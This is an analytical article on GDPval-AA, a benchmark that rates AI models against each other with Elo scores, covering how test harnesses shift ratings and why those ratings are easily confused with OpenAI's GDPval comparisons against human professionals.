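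Mollick's objection to AI judges is weaker when they only have to decide which of two models does better work. On the Remote Labor Index, for instance, an AI judge was far too lenient but still ranked the models in roughly the right order.

### Equal conditions, but no professional

GDPval-AA fixes a weakness of OpenAI's first ranking, in which OpenAI's models ran through an API and competitors' models ran in their companies' apps. The version 1 board shows how much that could matter, because it also rates five chat subscriptions. Four of them name a model that also ran in Stirrup:

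| Model | In its company's chat app | In Stirrup | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1319 | 1452 | 133 |
| GPT-5.1 | 1149 | 1227 | 78 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 972 | 1184 | 212 |
| Grok 4 | 882 | 989 | 107 |

All four did better in Stirrup, although the reasoning settings may not match exactly. Gemini 3 Pro's 212-point advantage gives its Stirrup deliverables an expected score of 77% against those from the app. OpenAI's first results for Google and xAI may therefore have understated the abilities of the underlying models.

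Because GDPval-AA tests every model under the same conditions, it leaves out the document tools and instructions that companies have added to ChatGPT and Claude and that office workers use. A developer that puts much of its effort into such tools will look worse in Stirrup than it does to its customers.

The ratings also can't show whether any model beats a professional. Version 2 seemed to during the summer, and systems-analysis.ru concluded that the leading models were comfortably above the human baseline. But version 2's ratings don't fit OpenAI's results. GPT-5.5's rating of 1531, against a human level of 1000, implies an expected score of about 95.5%. OpenAI's human graders preferred its work or called a tie in 84.9% of comparisons, which would be a lead of 300 points, not 531, even if every tie counted as a win. Both results favor the model, but version 2 overstated its lead.

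In version 2.1, a rating of 1600 corresponds to the performance of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and no rating represents human performance. The ranking could stay the same even if every model's work became worse than any professional's.

The similar names make the two measures easy to confuse. Artificial Analysis itself confused them on its June leaderboard, where it wrote that Claude Opus 4.8 "scores the highest on GDPval with a score of 1890". The unofficial leaderboard from December was also headed "GDPval", and appeared four days after OpenAI announced that GPT-5.2 outperformed industry professionals on GDPval. Someone who saw both could easily have thought 1474 measured GPT-5.2's lead over people, when it came from comparisons with other models. The units usually show which test a figure comes from. OpenAI reports results against professionals as percentages, while Elo ratings in the hundreds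 or thousands come from GDPval-AA.
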